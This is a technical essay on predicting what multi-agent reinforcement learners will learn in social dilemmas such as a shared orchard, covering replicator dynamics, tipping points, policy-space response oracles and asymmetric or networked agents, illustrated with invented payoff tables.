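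In Q-learning, an agent estimates what each choice will earn and usually takes the better one, but sometimes explores. A temperature τ controls how often. For a variant that updates the estimates for both policies at the same rate, the limit for small steps is

dp/dt = p(1 − p)[G(p)/τ − ln(p/(1 − p))].

The last term pulls the agents towards choosing at random. For ordinary Q-learning, Garrido-Merchán notes, the equation is only an approximation.

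More exploration can change the forecast for the orchard from cooperation to defection, even when the payoffs stay the same. At a temperature of 0.5, the tipping point rises from 0.62 to about 0.69, and agents that start above it end up cooperating 98% of the time. Above a temperature of about 0.75, the cooperative outcome disappears. At a temperature of 1, agents end up cooperating about 6% of the time wherever they start. However, *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for games in which actions change the environment.

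Many deep reinforcement-learning algorithms use policy gradients, which adjust a network's parameters in the direction that raises expected return. In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) derive an equation for a simple learner with one adjustable number per action. Apart from a constant, it replaces the p(1 − p) in the replicator equation with p²(1 − p)². The direction of change is the same, so the tipping point doesn't move, but learning slows much more sharply as p approaches 0 or 1. For a given gap in payoff, an agent following the replicator equation changes about 25 times more slowly at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.5, while one using policy gradients changes about 640 times more slowly. An agent that starts almost certain to use one policy may therefore still be using it when training ends, even if the other has a higher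 payoff.

Russell and colleagues also model the randomness of individual updates. For the same average progress, a larger learning rate makes the outcome more random. This matters most near a tipping point, where the average push is weak. In *The Price of Paranoia*, Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) analyse a two-player stag hunt in which hunting hare gives a sure payoff. At the tipping point, the two choices have the same expected payoff, but the partner's behaviour still adds noise to the agent's updates. A partner that is merely exploring can therefore push the agent below the tipping point, after which the average update favours defection. Ganguly and colleagues call this collapse irreversible, which is true of the average update, though a lucky run of cooperation could in principle reverse it.

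### What deep reinforcement learning changes

The formal results cover an agent that chooses among complete, frozen policies and learns which one earns the highest payoff, whereas an agent in the orchard learns which way to walk and which apples to leave. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics* points out that most work linking learning to evolution concerns one-shot games in which actions don't alter the environment. The empirical game is one-shot, but the agents learn in a game where they act repeatedly and their actions change the orchard.

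Large networks make this harder because an update that improves an agent's behaviour in one patch can also change its behaviour in another. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with tables or linear models has solid theory, but that whether deep reinforcement learning converges is still an open problem.

Simultaneous learning is probably the biggest departure. Garrido-Merchán stresses that an agent can treat its co-players as part of the environment only if their policies are frozen. In the orchard, C(3) assumes three co-players who follow one particular cooperating policy. If they change how they cooperate, C(3) and the tipping point change too. Perolat and colleagues' diagrams, which looked different after 500 and 3,000 episodes, suggest that such shifts can be large. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) argue in *Dynamics of Moral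 Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* that deriving equilibria in advance isn't always feasible for this reason, and that one has to simulate the learning itself. That may be right for a group as varied as theirs, in which 16 agents had nine different reward functions and chose their own partners. The objection is weaker for five similar agents that start far from a tipping point.

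Recent experiments support the general idea of basins, but they also show that payoffs alone don't determine their size. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of agents in a stag hunt from a grid of 441 starting points. With ordinary policy gradients, 27.0% of the starting points led to cooperation. With an opponent-aware rule, which accounts for how an agent's behaviour would affect its partner's learning, 42.6% did. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the success rates were 8% for ordinary policy gradients and 32–37% for opponent-aware rules. Their results with neural networks were in the same direction but much noisier.

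Agents' attitudes to risk can also determine the outcome. In a stag hunt with several steps, *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) reports that the most risk-averse agents learned to hunt hare, with a team return of about 20, while less risk-averse agents learned to hunt stag and got about 60. A table of the average return for each combination of strategies would be the same for both groups.

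These tests give reason to distrust any forecast that leaves out the learning rule. But they used small games designed to have known equilibria, so they don't show that an analyst could estimate C(x) and D(x) for an orchard and find the right tipping point for deep networks.

The replicator equation may fit better where people replace agents, for example if companies drop a model that earns little and adopt one that has done well for others. That is closer to imitation, which evolutionary models usually assume and which *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) contrasts with individual trial-and-error learning. Barfuss (2024), in *Supplementary Information for Collective Cooperative Intelligence*, cautions that imitation models work best when everyone has the same options and payoffs, and are harder to justify when agents differ or can't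 observe each other's behaviour. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses the equation this way. It starts with equal shares of three types of agent, all running on the language model Kimi-K2, and calculates from their measured payoffs which type would take over. Testing this forecast would require a population whose mix of agents actually changes.

### Writing the forecast

Before training begins, the analyst should specify the learning rule, the length of training and the assumption behind the prediction. Otherwise the analyst could cite α-Rank if the agents defect and payoff dominance if they cooperate. The analyst should also specify how to classify the trained agents, since they may not closely resemble either policy in the table.

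The starting conditions need as much care as the payoffs. If the agents are already trained, the analyst can measure how often each behaves like the cooperating policy. Newly initialised networks have no obvious place on the scale from p = 0 to p = 1, because they move more or less at random, which is neither cooperation nor defection. In that case the analyst can briefly train a few agents in other groups and see which policy they begin to resemble.

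Suppose such measurements suggest that the starting share in the orchard varies from run to run and is equally likely to take any value between 0.4 and 0.7. About 74% of this range lies below the tipping point of 0.62, so the replicator equation gives a 74% chance of universal defection and a 26% chance of universal cooperation. The analyst should reserve some probability for outcomes that the table doesn't include, such as agents driving each other off with beams. The amount is a matter of judgement, but reserving 10%, for example, leaves 67% for universal defection and 23% for universal cooperation.

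Errors in the payoffs make the tipping point uncertain too. With 128 episodes per entry, each gap between C(x) and D(x) has a standard error of 0.5. If these errors are independent, the standard error of the tipping point is about 0.05. A formal guarantee that every entry is within 0.5 of its true value would give a much wider range for the tipping point, from about 0.44 to 0.80. Neither figure accounts for differences between training seeds.

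The written forecast might then read:

> Five agents will train together for 3,000 episodes by policy gradient, with a starting share of cooperation between 0.4 and 0.7. In 67% of training runs all five will end up defecting, in 23% all five will cooperate, and in 10% they will do something else. The prediction assumes replicator dynamics with a tipping point of 0.62 (standard error 0.05).

To predict depletion as well, the analyst would add the number of apples left in the simulated episodes where everyone defected. A single training run that ended in cooperation would be weak evidence against this forecast. The analyst should expect about thirteen of twenty runs to end in universal defection. If only two or three did, something in the table or the assumed dynamics would have to be wrong.

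## Searching for policies the table left out

Agents in training can adopt any policy their networks can learn, so an equilibrium of the payoff table may no longer hold once one agent discovers a policy the analyst left out. Running more episodes makes the existing entries more accurate but doesn't add the missing policies.

Leaving policies out of the table can understate an agent's regret, which is the most it could gain by switching policies. Regret in the full game covers switches to any policy the agent could use, so it is at least as large as regret within the table and may be much larger. At an equilibrium of the table, no agent can gain by switching to another listed policy, but its regret in the full game is unknown because it might still gain by switching to an unlisted one.

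A computer can find the best possible reply to a profile in a small card game by searching the whole game tree. That search isn't feasible in an orchard game with a thousand steps, but an analyst can train an agent to look for a good reply.

### Testing a forecast with one new agent

The basic test has five steps:

1. Freeze the policies in the predicted profile. If the forecast is a mixture, draw each co-player's policy afresh at the start of every episode.
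2. Replace one agent with a new one and train it to maximise its own return while the others stay frozen.
3. Freeze the new agent as well. In fresh episodes, compare its return with what the agent it replaced would have earned.
4. If the new agent earns more by a clear margin, add its policy to the table and simulate the profiles that are now missing.
5. Solve the enlarged table and test its equilibria in the same way.

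Because the co-players are frozen, the training in step 2 is an ordinary single-agent problem. Training several new agents from different seeds is worthwhile, but the analyst should measure the best one's gain again in new episodes, because the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. If the predicted profile contains more than one policy, each needs its own test, since an agent that replaces a cooperator faces different co-players from one that replaces a defector.

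### A third policy for the constructed orchard

In the two-policy orchard, the most likely outcome was universal defection, in which each of the five agents earns 5. Suppose the analyst freezes the policies of four defectors and trains a fifth agent against them. The new agent learns to guard one patch, firing its beam at anyone who comes near and leaving enough apples for the patch to regrow, much as the only armed agent did in Perolat and colleagues' version of Harvest. If it earns 9 instead of the 5 it would earn by defecting, universal defection has a regret of at least 4 in the full game, even though it has none within the old table.

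Five agents with three policies can form 21 profiles, and the analyst has already simulated six, so 15 remain. These invented payoffs cover the profiles without cooperators:

| Guarding co-players | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard's return | 9 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Defector's return | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A few guards do well, but too many fight over the same patches. With three guards and two defectors, each guard earns 6 and would earn 4 by defecting, while each defector earns 4 and would earn 3 by guarding. If switching to cooperation would earn a guard 3 and a defector 2, this profile is an equilibrium of the enlarged table, and universal defection no longer is.

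The average return rises only from 5 to 5.2, but the forecast changes from a bare orchard to one in which the guarded patches survive.

Universal cooperation needs a separate test. If a guard among four cooperators earns 13, less than the 14 earned by the cooperator it replaced, then switching to guarding doesn't break that equilibrium, but switching to some other policy still might.

### Policy-space response oracles

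Economists and computer scientists automated this kind of search before deep learning. According to the survey by Wellman and colleagues, researchers studying auctions used genetic algorithms from 2006 and reinforcement learning from 2009 to generate new trading strategies, which outperformed the hand-written ones. Lanctot and colleagues generalised the procedure in 2017 and used deep networks, under the name policy-space response oracles (PSRO). It runs as follows:

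1. Start with one or more policies for each player. (Lanctot and colleagues began with a policy that acts at random.)
2. Estimate the payoffs for every combination of policies, which gives an empirical game.
3. Use some rule to choose a mixture over each player's policies.
4. For each player, train a new policy against co-players whose policies come from that mixture. This policy is an approximate best response, and the training procedure that produces it is the "oracle".
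5. Add the new policies to the game, estimate the missing payoffs, and return to step 3.

Interchangeable agents can share one set of policies, so each round needs only one new policy. The search usually ends when new policies no longer score noticeably higher than the mixture, or when the computing budget runs out.

### Which opponents to train against

The mixture in step 3 determines what the new agent experiences, and therefore what it can learn to exploit. One natural choice is a Nash equilibrium of the current table, as in double oracle, an older method that PSRO generalises. Lanctot and colleagues warn that outside two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, this choice makes the new policies overfit to one equilibrium. In the two-policy orchard, new agents would train only against defectors if the solver always returned universal defection. The search could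 then run for many rounds without testing whether any new policy profits from universal cooperation.

Other rules give new agents more varied co-players. Weighting all existing policies equally reproduces the classic method of fictitious play. Lanctot and colleagues' rule, projected replicator dynamics, follows the replicator equation but never lets a policy's share fall below γ/n, where n is the number of policies. In a simplified poker game, they came closest to equilibrium with γ = 0.4. With three policies, that value would make each co-player use every policy at least 13% of the time. However, a good reply to this mix may be a poor reply to the predicted profile, so the analyst must still measure the reply's gain against that profile.

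Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, considered rules that choose the mixture from the table's payoffs alone. They proved that for any such rule and any number N, there is a two-player game with N strategies in which the search either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding all N strategies, even if every best response is exact. In some of these games, a rule that also used payoffs from outside the table would need only a few rounds.

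To fix this, they train candidate replies to several different mixtures. For each candidate, they estimate how exploitable the least exploitable mixture would be if the candidate were added to the table, and then add the one that makes this figure lowest. In their experiments, this came closer to equilibrium than earlier versions of PSRO while adding far fewer policies.

Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, had a language model rewrite the code that chooses the mixture and kept the versions that worked best. They compared the results with five standard rules on 18 games, using exact best responses to rule out differences in training. The new rule and a simpler one that the researchers distilled from it both ranked in the top three on every game. The games came from five families, including poker, liar's dice and Battleship.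 Li and colleagues leave cooperative games to future work, so nobody yet knows whether these rules would help with an orchard.

### What it means for the search to stop

In a finite two-player zero-sum game, double oracle with exact best responses eventually reaches an equilibrium of the full game. All equilibria of such a game give a player the same expected payoff, so it hardly matters which one the search finds. Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning*, point out that PSRO also applies in principle to games with many players whose interests partly coincide. In those games, however, equilibria can differ in payoff. The two-policy orchard has one equilibrium worth 5 to each agent and another worth 14, and a search could stop at either. Convergence means that the search found no profitable switch from the profile where it stopped.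 It doesn't rule out other equilibria or show that learning agents would end up at this one.

An analyst should therefore test every equilibrium of the table and repeat the search from different initial policies. It can also help to discard equilibria that rest on threats an agent would not want to carry out, such as a guard's threat to keep firing when it would do better to go back to picking apples. A subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such threats because it has to remain an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2025), in *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO*, kept some of the order of moves in their empirical games, which included a bargaining game. Their search converged faster when new policies responded to subgame perfect equilibria instead of ordinary Nash equilibria.

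A search that hasn't finished may also have made the forecast worse. Wellman and colleagues' survey gives a two-player example with four strategies:

| Row player's payoff | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strategy 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Strategy 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Strategy 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

If the analyst adds the strategies in numerical order, the predicted equilibrium is always for both players to use the newest one. The regret of this prediction in the full game is 3 at first, then 4, then 5, and falls to zero when strategy 4 is added. An analyst who instead added the best response to strategy 1 would have found strategy 4 immediately.

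Best responses don't guarantee steady progress either. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) shows that exploitability fluctuates from round to round under standard PSRO. It proposes training against the mixture of existing policies with the lowest regret in the full game, which makes exploitability fluctuate much less. That regret has to be estimated too, and Wellman and colleagues report that other rules can work better in games that aren't zero-sum.

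### How much a failed search tells the analyst

Each test gives a lower bound on regret in the full game. If a new agent gains 4, regret is at least 4 (apart from sampling error). If it gains nothing, regret could still be 4, because the agent may have trained too briefly, explored too little or had too small a network. A failure to find a profitable policy is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the search.

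In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) report how they estimated regret in three games of simulated movement where they couldn't calculate it exactly. For each player, they trained three new agents from different starting networks, gave each 100,000 episodes (twice the budget for an ordinary round of their search), and used the most successful one for the estimate. An orchard forecast could report its test in the same way.

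*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a weak search can miss. The researchers had a language model write each best response as a computer program. They applied PSRO to rock-paper-scissors over 1,000 rounds, then played the final mixtures against 43 hand-written programs that had not been part of the search. When the model wrote each policy in a single attempt, the mixture lost by about 67 points on average to the opponent it did worst against. When an evolutionary search improved each program, the loss was about 25, although results varied widely between runs. A mixture of conventionally trained neural networks lost by about 423, so the search that produced those networks had missed simple ways to beat them.

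Code also lets a forecaster see why a new policy is profitable and judge whether agents in training are likely to discover it.

An analyst can check the strength of a search by hiding a policy known to be profitable and seeing whether the search finds it. In the orchard, this would mean removing the guard from the table and training new agents against four defectors to see whether they learn to guard or find something at least as good. If they don't, their failure to improve on universal cooperation is only weak evidence that no policy can.

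More searching doesn't always improve a prediction. If the real agents will train for 3,000 episodes, a test that trains for 300 could miss policies they will find easily, while one that trains for three million could reject a forecast because of a policy they would never reach. It makes sense to test first with the algorithm, network and training budget the real agents will have, then with a larger budget to see how long the forecast might hold if training continued.

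Some policies will escape even a perfect search by a single agent. Suppose a conditional cooperator spares thinning patches as long as its co-players do, and takes everything once they don't. These invented payoffs are for groups that contain only conditional cooperators and defectors:

| Conditionally cooperating co-players | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator's return | 4.8 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 14 |
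| Defector's return | 5 | 5.5 | 6 | 6.5 | 7 |

Among four defectors, the conditional cooperator earns 4.8 where a defector would earn 5, because it waits to see what the others do. The test would therefore reject it. But two conditional cooperators among three defectors earn 7 each. Under the replicator equation, this policy takes over from defection once its share exceeds about 3%, whereas unconditional cooperation needed 62%. Universal defection is still an equilibrium, but a forecaster should no longer expect it from most starting points.

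### What the search costs

Every round of PSRO requires at least one full training run, then more simulation to fill in the table. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Free PSRO*, found that simulating games took up most of the running time. They keep only a limited number of policies, discarding others as new ones arrive. That suits a search for strong play, but a policy that looks redundant in one mixture might matter in another, so a forecaster should be wary of discarding it.

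Standard PSRO runs separate training episodes for each player's new policy. Bighashdel and colleagues reduce training by running one set of episodes that all the players learn from. The simplest version did badly in Leduc poker, a small card game, because the recorded games had few examples of players trying something new. When players sometimes used their unfinished new policies during data collection, the method nearly matched standard PSRO while using half as many training episodes.

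### A late addition in the routing study

Wellman and colleagues' 2013 study of protocol compliance shows how much can depend on one late addition. The protocol, introduction-based routing, lets a computer connect to a stranger only if a computer already connected to both introduces them. Each computer tracks the others' reputations and is supposed to act on reports of attacks. A policy was a list of settings, such as how bad a reputation must be before the computer refuses a connection. The researchers classed certain ranges of settings as compliant.

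They began with a few hand-written policies for each of four roles (clients, servers, internet service providers and the root computers that link the providers). After solving the game, they looked for a non-compliant policy that would do better against the most compliant equilibrium, and a compliant policy that would do better against the least compliant one. This tested any conclusion about compliance by trying to overturn it. In each search, they made small changes to the settings of policies already in use, simulated the results and continued from the best two until the payoff stopped rising.

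In the largest network, with almost 5,000 computers, the search found a compliant server policy that clearly beat the one the protocol's designers had recommended. Servers used it in every low-regret equilibrium. In another network, with 2,045 computers, 33 rounds of searching left a single equilibrium in which only the clients complied. The search found the policy those clients used in the last round. If the researchers had stopped one round earlier, the only equilibrium would have had clients, servers and root computers all complying, and they would have drawn the opposite conclusion about servers and root computers, two of the four roles.

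Wellman and colleagues treat the servers' non-compliance as weak evidence. A server using the best compliant policy would have earned only 22 points less, when servers typically earned more than a million, and the non-compliant policy was close to the researchers' dividing line between the two classes. The forecast therefore changed less than the labels "compliant" and "non-compliant" make it seem. Still, a forecaster should report when adding a policy last changed the result, because a forecast that changed in the final round may well change again.

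### Does the search become joint training?

A sceptic could object that a search strong enough to find every profitable policy would amount to the joint training it is supposed to predict. There is some support for this in Lanctot and colleagues' description of ordinary independent learning as the special case of PSRO in which all the mixture's weight is on policies that are still learning. A long search may also take more compute than joint training, since every round requires another training run.

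Joint training, in which agents learn by playing each other, may be a better choice than PSRO if the aim is to produce strong agents. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) compared methods in more than 7,000 training runs on five two-player zero-sum games, for which exploitability could be calculated exactly. PSRO did no better than well-tuned policy-gradient methods that trained agents this way. Bighashdel and colleagues did find PSRO less exploitable than independent learning in their movement games, but they ran only three seeds and had only estimates of regret. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that poor tuning explains many earlier results in which simple methods lost.

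Training one agent against four frozen defectors takes less compute than training five agents at once, at least for the first few rounds, and gives a forecaster a result that is easier to interpret. If the agent gains 4 by guarding, the forecaster knows that an agent has a reason to guard when all the others defect. If five agents train together and some end up guarding, the forecaster has to work out whether guarding raised an agent's payoff from the start or only after the others had changed.

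Freezing the co-players gives this clarity, but it also prevents them from responding. The guard's return of 9 depends on four defectors that keep walking into its beam, whereas agents in joint training could learn to stay away or fire back. A lone learner also can't find arrangements that two agents have to develop together, such as the conditional cooperation above. Training two new agents among three frozen defectors might find it, but that would be small-scale joint training.

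PSRO may even fill the table with policies unlike those that joint training produces. Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of agents to play laser tag, then swapped partners between training runs. On the smallest map, independently trained agents earned 34% less with partners from other runs than with their own. Agents trained with a parallel version of PSRO earned only 5.5% less. Policies that work with many partners make a payoff table more reliable for new groups. But if the agents in the orchard will train together and develop habits that work only with each other, a table of these policies could be a poor model of them.

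## Allowing for agents that differ or meet only some of the others

A Schelling diagram treats agents as interchangeable, which combines two assumptions that Wellman and colleagues name separately. A game is anonymous if an agent's payoff depends only on how many of the others use each policy, not on which ones do. An anonymous game is symmetric if every agent also has the same payoff function. An orchard with fast and slow pickers may be anonymous but not symmetric, and one where agents share trees only with their neighbours is neither.

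Shuffling policies among starting positions averages over such differences. This is fine if the real agents will also start in random places. But if each agent will always keep its own speed or corner of the orchard, the diagram describes an average agent that matches none of the real ones.

### Agents with different abilities or rewards

Suppose two fast agents and two slow ones share an orchard. A fast agent that strips a patch can reach the next one before anybody else. A slow agent that strips its own patch finds the others already picked. The analyst should count cooperators separately for each role, which might give these invented payoffs:

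| Fast cooperators | Slow cooperators | Fast cooperator's return | Fast defector's return | Slow cooperator's return | Slow defector's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 8 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 10 | – | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 7 | – | – | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | – | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | – | 8 | 6 |
| 0 | 2 | – | 12 | 6 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 9 | 14 | 8 | – |
| 2 | 2 | 11 | – | 10 | – |

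If everyone cooperates (last row), a fast agent can raise its return from 11 to 14 by defecting, while a slow agent that defects would lower its return from 10 to 6. In every other profile too, fast agents gain 3 by defecting and slow agents lose 4. In the only equilibrium, the fast agents defect and earn 12 each, and the slow agents cooperate and earn 6 each.

An analyst who ignored the roles and shuffled the agents would get these averages instead:

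| Cooperating co-players, x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator's return, C(x) | 4.5 | 6.5 | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| Defector's return, D(x) | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

The cooperator's curve is higher everywhere, so the analyst would predict universal cooperation and an average return of 10.5. In fact half the agents would defect, and the average would be 9.

Wellman and colleagues call a game role-symmetric if the agents within each role are interchangeable. With two policies, a role with n agents can have anything from 0 to n cooperators, so the number of profiles is the product of n + 1 over all the roles. The orchard above has nine profiles, compared with five if all its agents shared one role. Ten agents split evenly between two roles have 36, compared with 11. If every agent has its own role, the table is as large as it would be without roles. When the roles aren't obvious, the analyst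 can look for them in the payoffs. Wellman and colleagues cite work from 2008 that used clustering to sort many players into two roles, then fitted a payoff function for each role.

*Fairness over Equality* calls a dilemma asymmetric if at least one of the four two-player payoffs (R, T, S and P) differs between two agents and the conditions for a social dilemma hold for both. This definition is too broad and too narrow for forecasting. One of the paper's examples is a prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner has a previous conviction and serves five extra years whatever happens. The game is asymmetric, but each prisoner still saves one year by defecting, so the forecast doesn't change. The orchard with fast and slow agents doesn't qualify, because the slow agents have no reason to defect.

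The paper also includes a version of Harvest in which five agents earn 1.5 points per apple and five earn 0.5. The separate curves for the two types show that both earn more by defecting. Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by a constant can't change which policy gives it a higher reward, so the difference in rewards is no reason to expect the two types to choose differently. But when the agents trained together, the low-reward agents fired their beams more than the high-reward ones. The separate curves correctly showed the direction of each type's incentive but didn't predict this difference.

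### Help that an agent can't return

Roles don't help if the important question is who cooperates with whom. Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning*, represent cooperation as a network of arrows. The arrow from agent i to agent j has a weight between 0, if i defects against j, and 1, if i cooperates fully with j. A circular dilemma contains a ring of three or more agents that meets four conditions:

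- Each agent gains when the one before it helps.
- Each agent loses by helping the one after it.
- No agent can directly help the one before it.
- At some level of cooperation, a little more help is worth more to the receiver than it costs the giver.

The test game, Collect, has four agents in separate rooms where coloured coins appear. When an agent picks up a coin, the agent of that coin's colour gets 2 points, and the collector loses 1 if the coin is not its own colour. In the circular version, A's room has only B's coins, B's has only C's, C's has only D's, and D's has only A's. If each agent collects one coin, each nets 1 point.

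If only two agents collect a coin, the payoffs depend on which two. When A and B collect, A loses 1, B nets 1, C gains 2 and D gets nothing. When A and C collect, they lose 1 each, while B and D gain 2 each. The number of cooperators and the group's total are the same in both cases, so a Schelling diagram would represent them as one profile.

The structure also affects which policies can sustain cooperation. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move. Le Gléau and colleagues combined it with policies trained with reinforcement learning. When the coins allowed agents to help each other in pairs, four such agents earned a total of about 0.64 points per step. In the circular version they earned 0.06, not much more than the 0.02 that selfish agents earned, because B cannot repay A directly. A variant that looked for rings of agents through which help could return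 to the giver earned 0.65.

That variant depends on good information, though. In a separate test of the circular game, a single agent facing three agents of this type earned more by cooperating if the three knew who was helping whom, but more by defecting if they had to infer it from behaviour. A payoff table for such a game should therefore specify whom each policy helps and what the agents using it can observe.

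### Agents linked by a network

A network can also change which outcomes are stable. Suppose six agents pick apples in two separate groves, three to a grove, so each agent has two neighbours. These payoffs are invented:

| Cooperating neighbours | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator's return | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Defector's return | 4 | 6 | 7 |

An agent does better by cooperating only if both its neighbours cooperate. If the only three cooperators share a grove, each earns 9 and would earn 7 by defecting. The defectors in the other grove earn 4 each and would earn 2 by cooperating. No agent gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium in which one grove survives. If two of the three cooperators are in one grove and the third is in the other, they earn 5, 5 and 2, and all three would gain by defecting.

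A cooperator earns 4.5 on average across all the ways to place three cooperators, and would earn 5.5 by defecting. A Schelling diagram for the six agents would therefore show only two equilibria, universal cooperation and universal defection, and would omit the outcome in which half the trees die.

The analyst can fix this by putting the number of cooperating neighbours on the horizontal axis. More generally, the analyst can use what Wellman and colleagues call a graphical game, in which each agent's payoff depends only on the agents near it. The table above would still have six entries with a hundred agents in groves of three, but it would be wrong if agents could move to another grove after stripping their own.

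In the water system that Pretorius and colleagues studied, all four controllers drew on the same plant. Each controller opened or closed a valve and earned reward for the water it delivered to its sector, such as industry or agriculture. The network linking the controllers determined what information they shared and whose rewards counted towards their own objective. The researchers trained the controllers with seven algorithms, all based on advantage actor-critic, in which one neural network chooses actions and another estimates how good the situation is. The controllers learned independently with one algorithm. With three others (NA2C, FPrint and ConseNet), they shared information with their neighbours but sent no messages. With the remaining three (DIAL, CommNet and NeurComm), they also learned what messages to send.

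Pretorius and colleagues trained controllers with the plant refilling at different rates to get both types of policy, then measured restraint, the share of time a valve stayed closed. They counted policies with more than 35% restraint as cooperating and those with less than 25% as defecting. They then mixed the two types in episodes of 100 steps, with the plant starting at 0.5 units of water and gaining 0.055 per step. An open valve lets out 0.025 per step, so the plant can support only 2.2 open valves on average, which requires 45% restraint from four controllers. Four controllers with just over 35% restraint would all count as cooperators but would empty the plant in about 50 steps.

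They varied α, the weight of neighbours' rewards in each controller's objective. At α = 0 a controller learns only from its own reward, and at α = 1 its neighbours' rewards count as much as its own. At the lowest refill rate, controllers trained independently or with NA2C or FPrint kept their valves closed about 2% of the time with α = 0, a third of the time with α = 0.1, and two thirds with α = 1. Controllers trained with the other four algorithms kept theirs closed about 50% of the time even at α = 0.

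Changing α also changed the diagrams. At α = 0, the three least restrained algorithms produced too few cooperating policies to fill in the profile where all four controllers cooperate. At α = 0.1, Pretorius and colleagues found a social dilemma for every algorithm except NeurComm, whose controllers never gained by defecting. They present this as a strength of NeurComm, but the evidence for ranking the algorithms is weak. At α = 0, only DIAL and CommNet had an equilibrium in which all four controllers cooperated and the group did best. Some payoff estimates also came from samples with no variation.

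All of these diagrams count cooperators without distinguishing their places in the network. That would be a problem if, for example, the controllers formed a line. The two in the middle would each have two neighbours' rewards in their objectives and the two at the ends would each have only one, so a single pair of curves would mix different incentives.

### Different motives and a choice of partners

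If agents can choose their partners, the network itself depends on how they behave. Take the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with R = 3, P = 1, T = 4 and S = 0. Let q_C be the chance that a cooperator's partner cooperates, and q_D the chance that a defector's partner does. A cooperator earns 3q_C per game on average and a defector 4q_D + (1 − q_D) = 1 + 3q_D. Cooperation therefore pays more if

q_C − q_D > 1/3.

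When partners are random, cooperators and defectors are equally likely to meet a cooperator, so defection always earns more. Partner choice can make cooperation earn more without changing any payoff in the matrix, and popular agents also play more games.

*Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) reports that pairs of Q-learning agents with no choice of partner learned to defect every time. Agents that could choose also defected at first, but then learned to pick partners that had cooperated, and mutual cooperation increased. Russell and colleagues prove that, under the selection rules they study, cooperation can emerge only if agents' behaviour varies. If potential partners all behave alike, an agent can't reward cooperation by choosing between them.

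The agents that Tennant and colleagues studied also differed in what they wanted. In each of 30,000 episodes, every one of 16 agents saw the others' latest moves, chose a partner and played one round of this prisoner's dilemma. Selfish agents learned from their own points. The four prosocial types were:

- utilitarian agents, which learned from both players' total;
- kind agents, rewarded for cooperating;
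- equality-seeking agents, rewarded for equal payoffs;
- norm-following agents, penalised for defecting against a partner whose last move was to cooperate.

Four antisocial types had roughly the opposite rewards. Tennant and colleagues trained nine populations 20 times each. Every population had eight agents of one type and one of every other type.

The four populations with a prosocial majority each contained 11 prosocial agents, four antisocial ones and one selfish one. A diagram that counted prosocial agents would put all four populations at the same point, but they behaved differently. About 70% of agents ended up cooperating when the majority was utilitarian or kind, about 60% when it was norm-following, and fewer when it was equality-seeking. Selfish agents mostly defected, but in the population with an equality-seeking majority they cooperated almost 40% of the time.

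The norm-following agents learned to cooperate almost always, yet they tended to choose partners that defected against them, and they earned the fewest game points of any type. This choice suited their own reward, which penalised only defecting against a cooperator. All agents acted at random 5% of the time, so even a norm-following agent that had learned to cooperate would occasionally defect. Doing so brought no penalty if its partner always defected.

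An analyst forecasting for such a group should therefore give each motive its own role, use the agents' own rewards to predict their choices, and use game points to judge the result. The separate roles make the payoff table much larger. With two policies, a group with one role of eight agents and eight single-agent roles has 9 × 2⁸ = 2,304 profiles, compared with 17 for 16 interchangeable agents. The simulator also has to let agents choose partners, because payoffs from random pairings would leave out the main reason to cooperate.

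### Swapping the cooperators

Before building a larger table, the analyst can check whether it is necessary:

1. Fix the number of cooperators, preferably near a point where C(x) and D(x) cross.
2. List different ways to assign the cooperating policy. With two cooperators among five agents there are ten.
3. Run the same number of episodes for each assignment on the same range of maps, without shuffling the agents' positions or abilities.
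4. Record every agent's average return, as well as the averages for cooperators and defectors.
5. Compare the spread between assignments with the spread that sampling error alone would produce.

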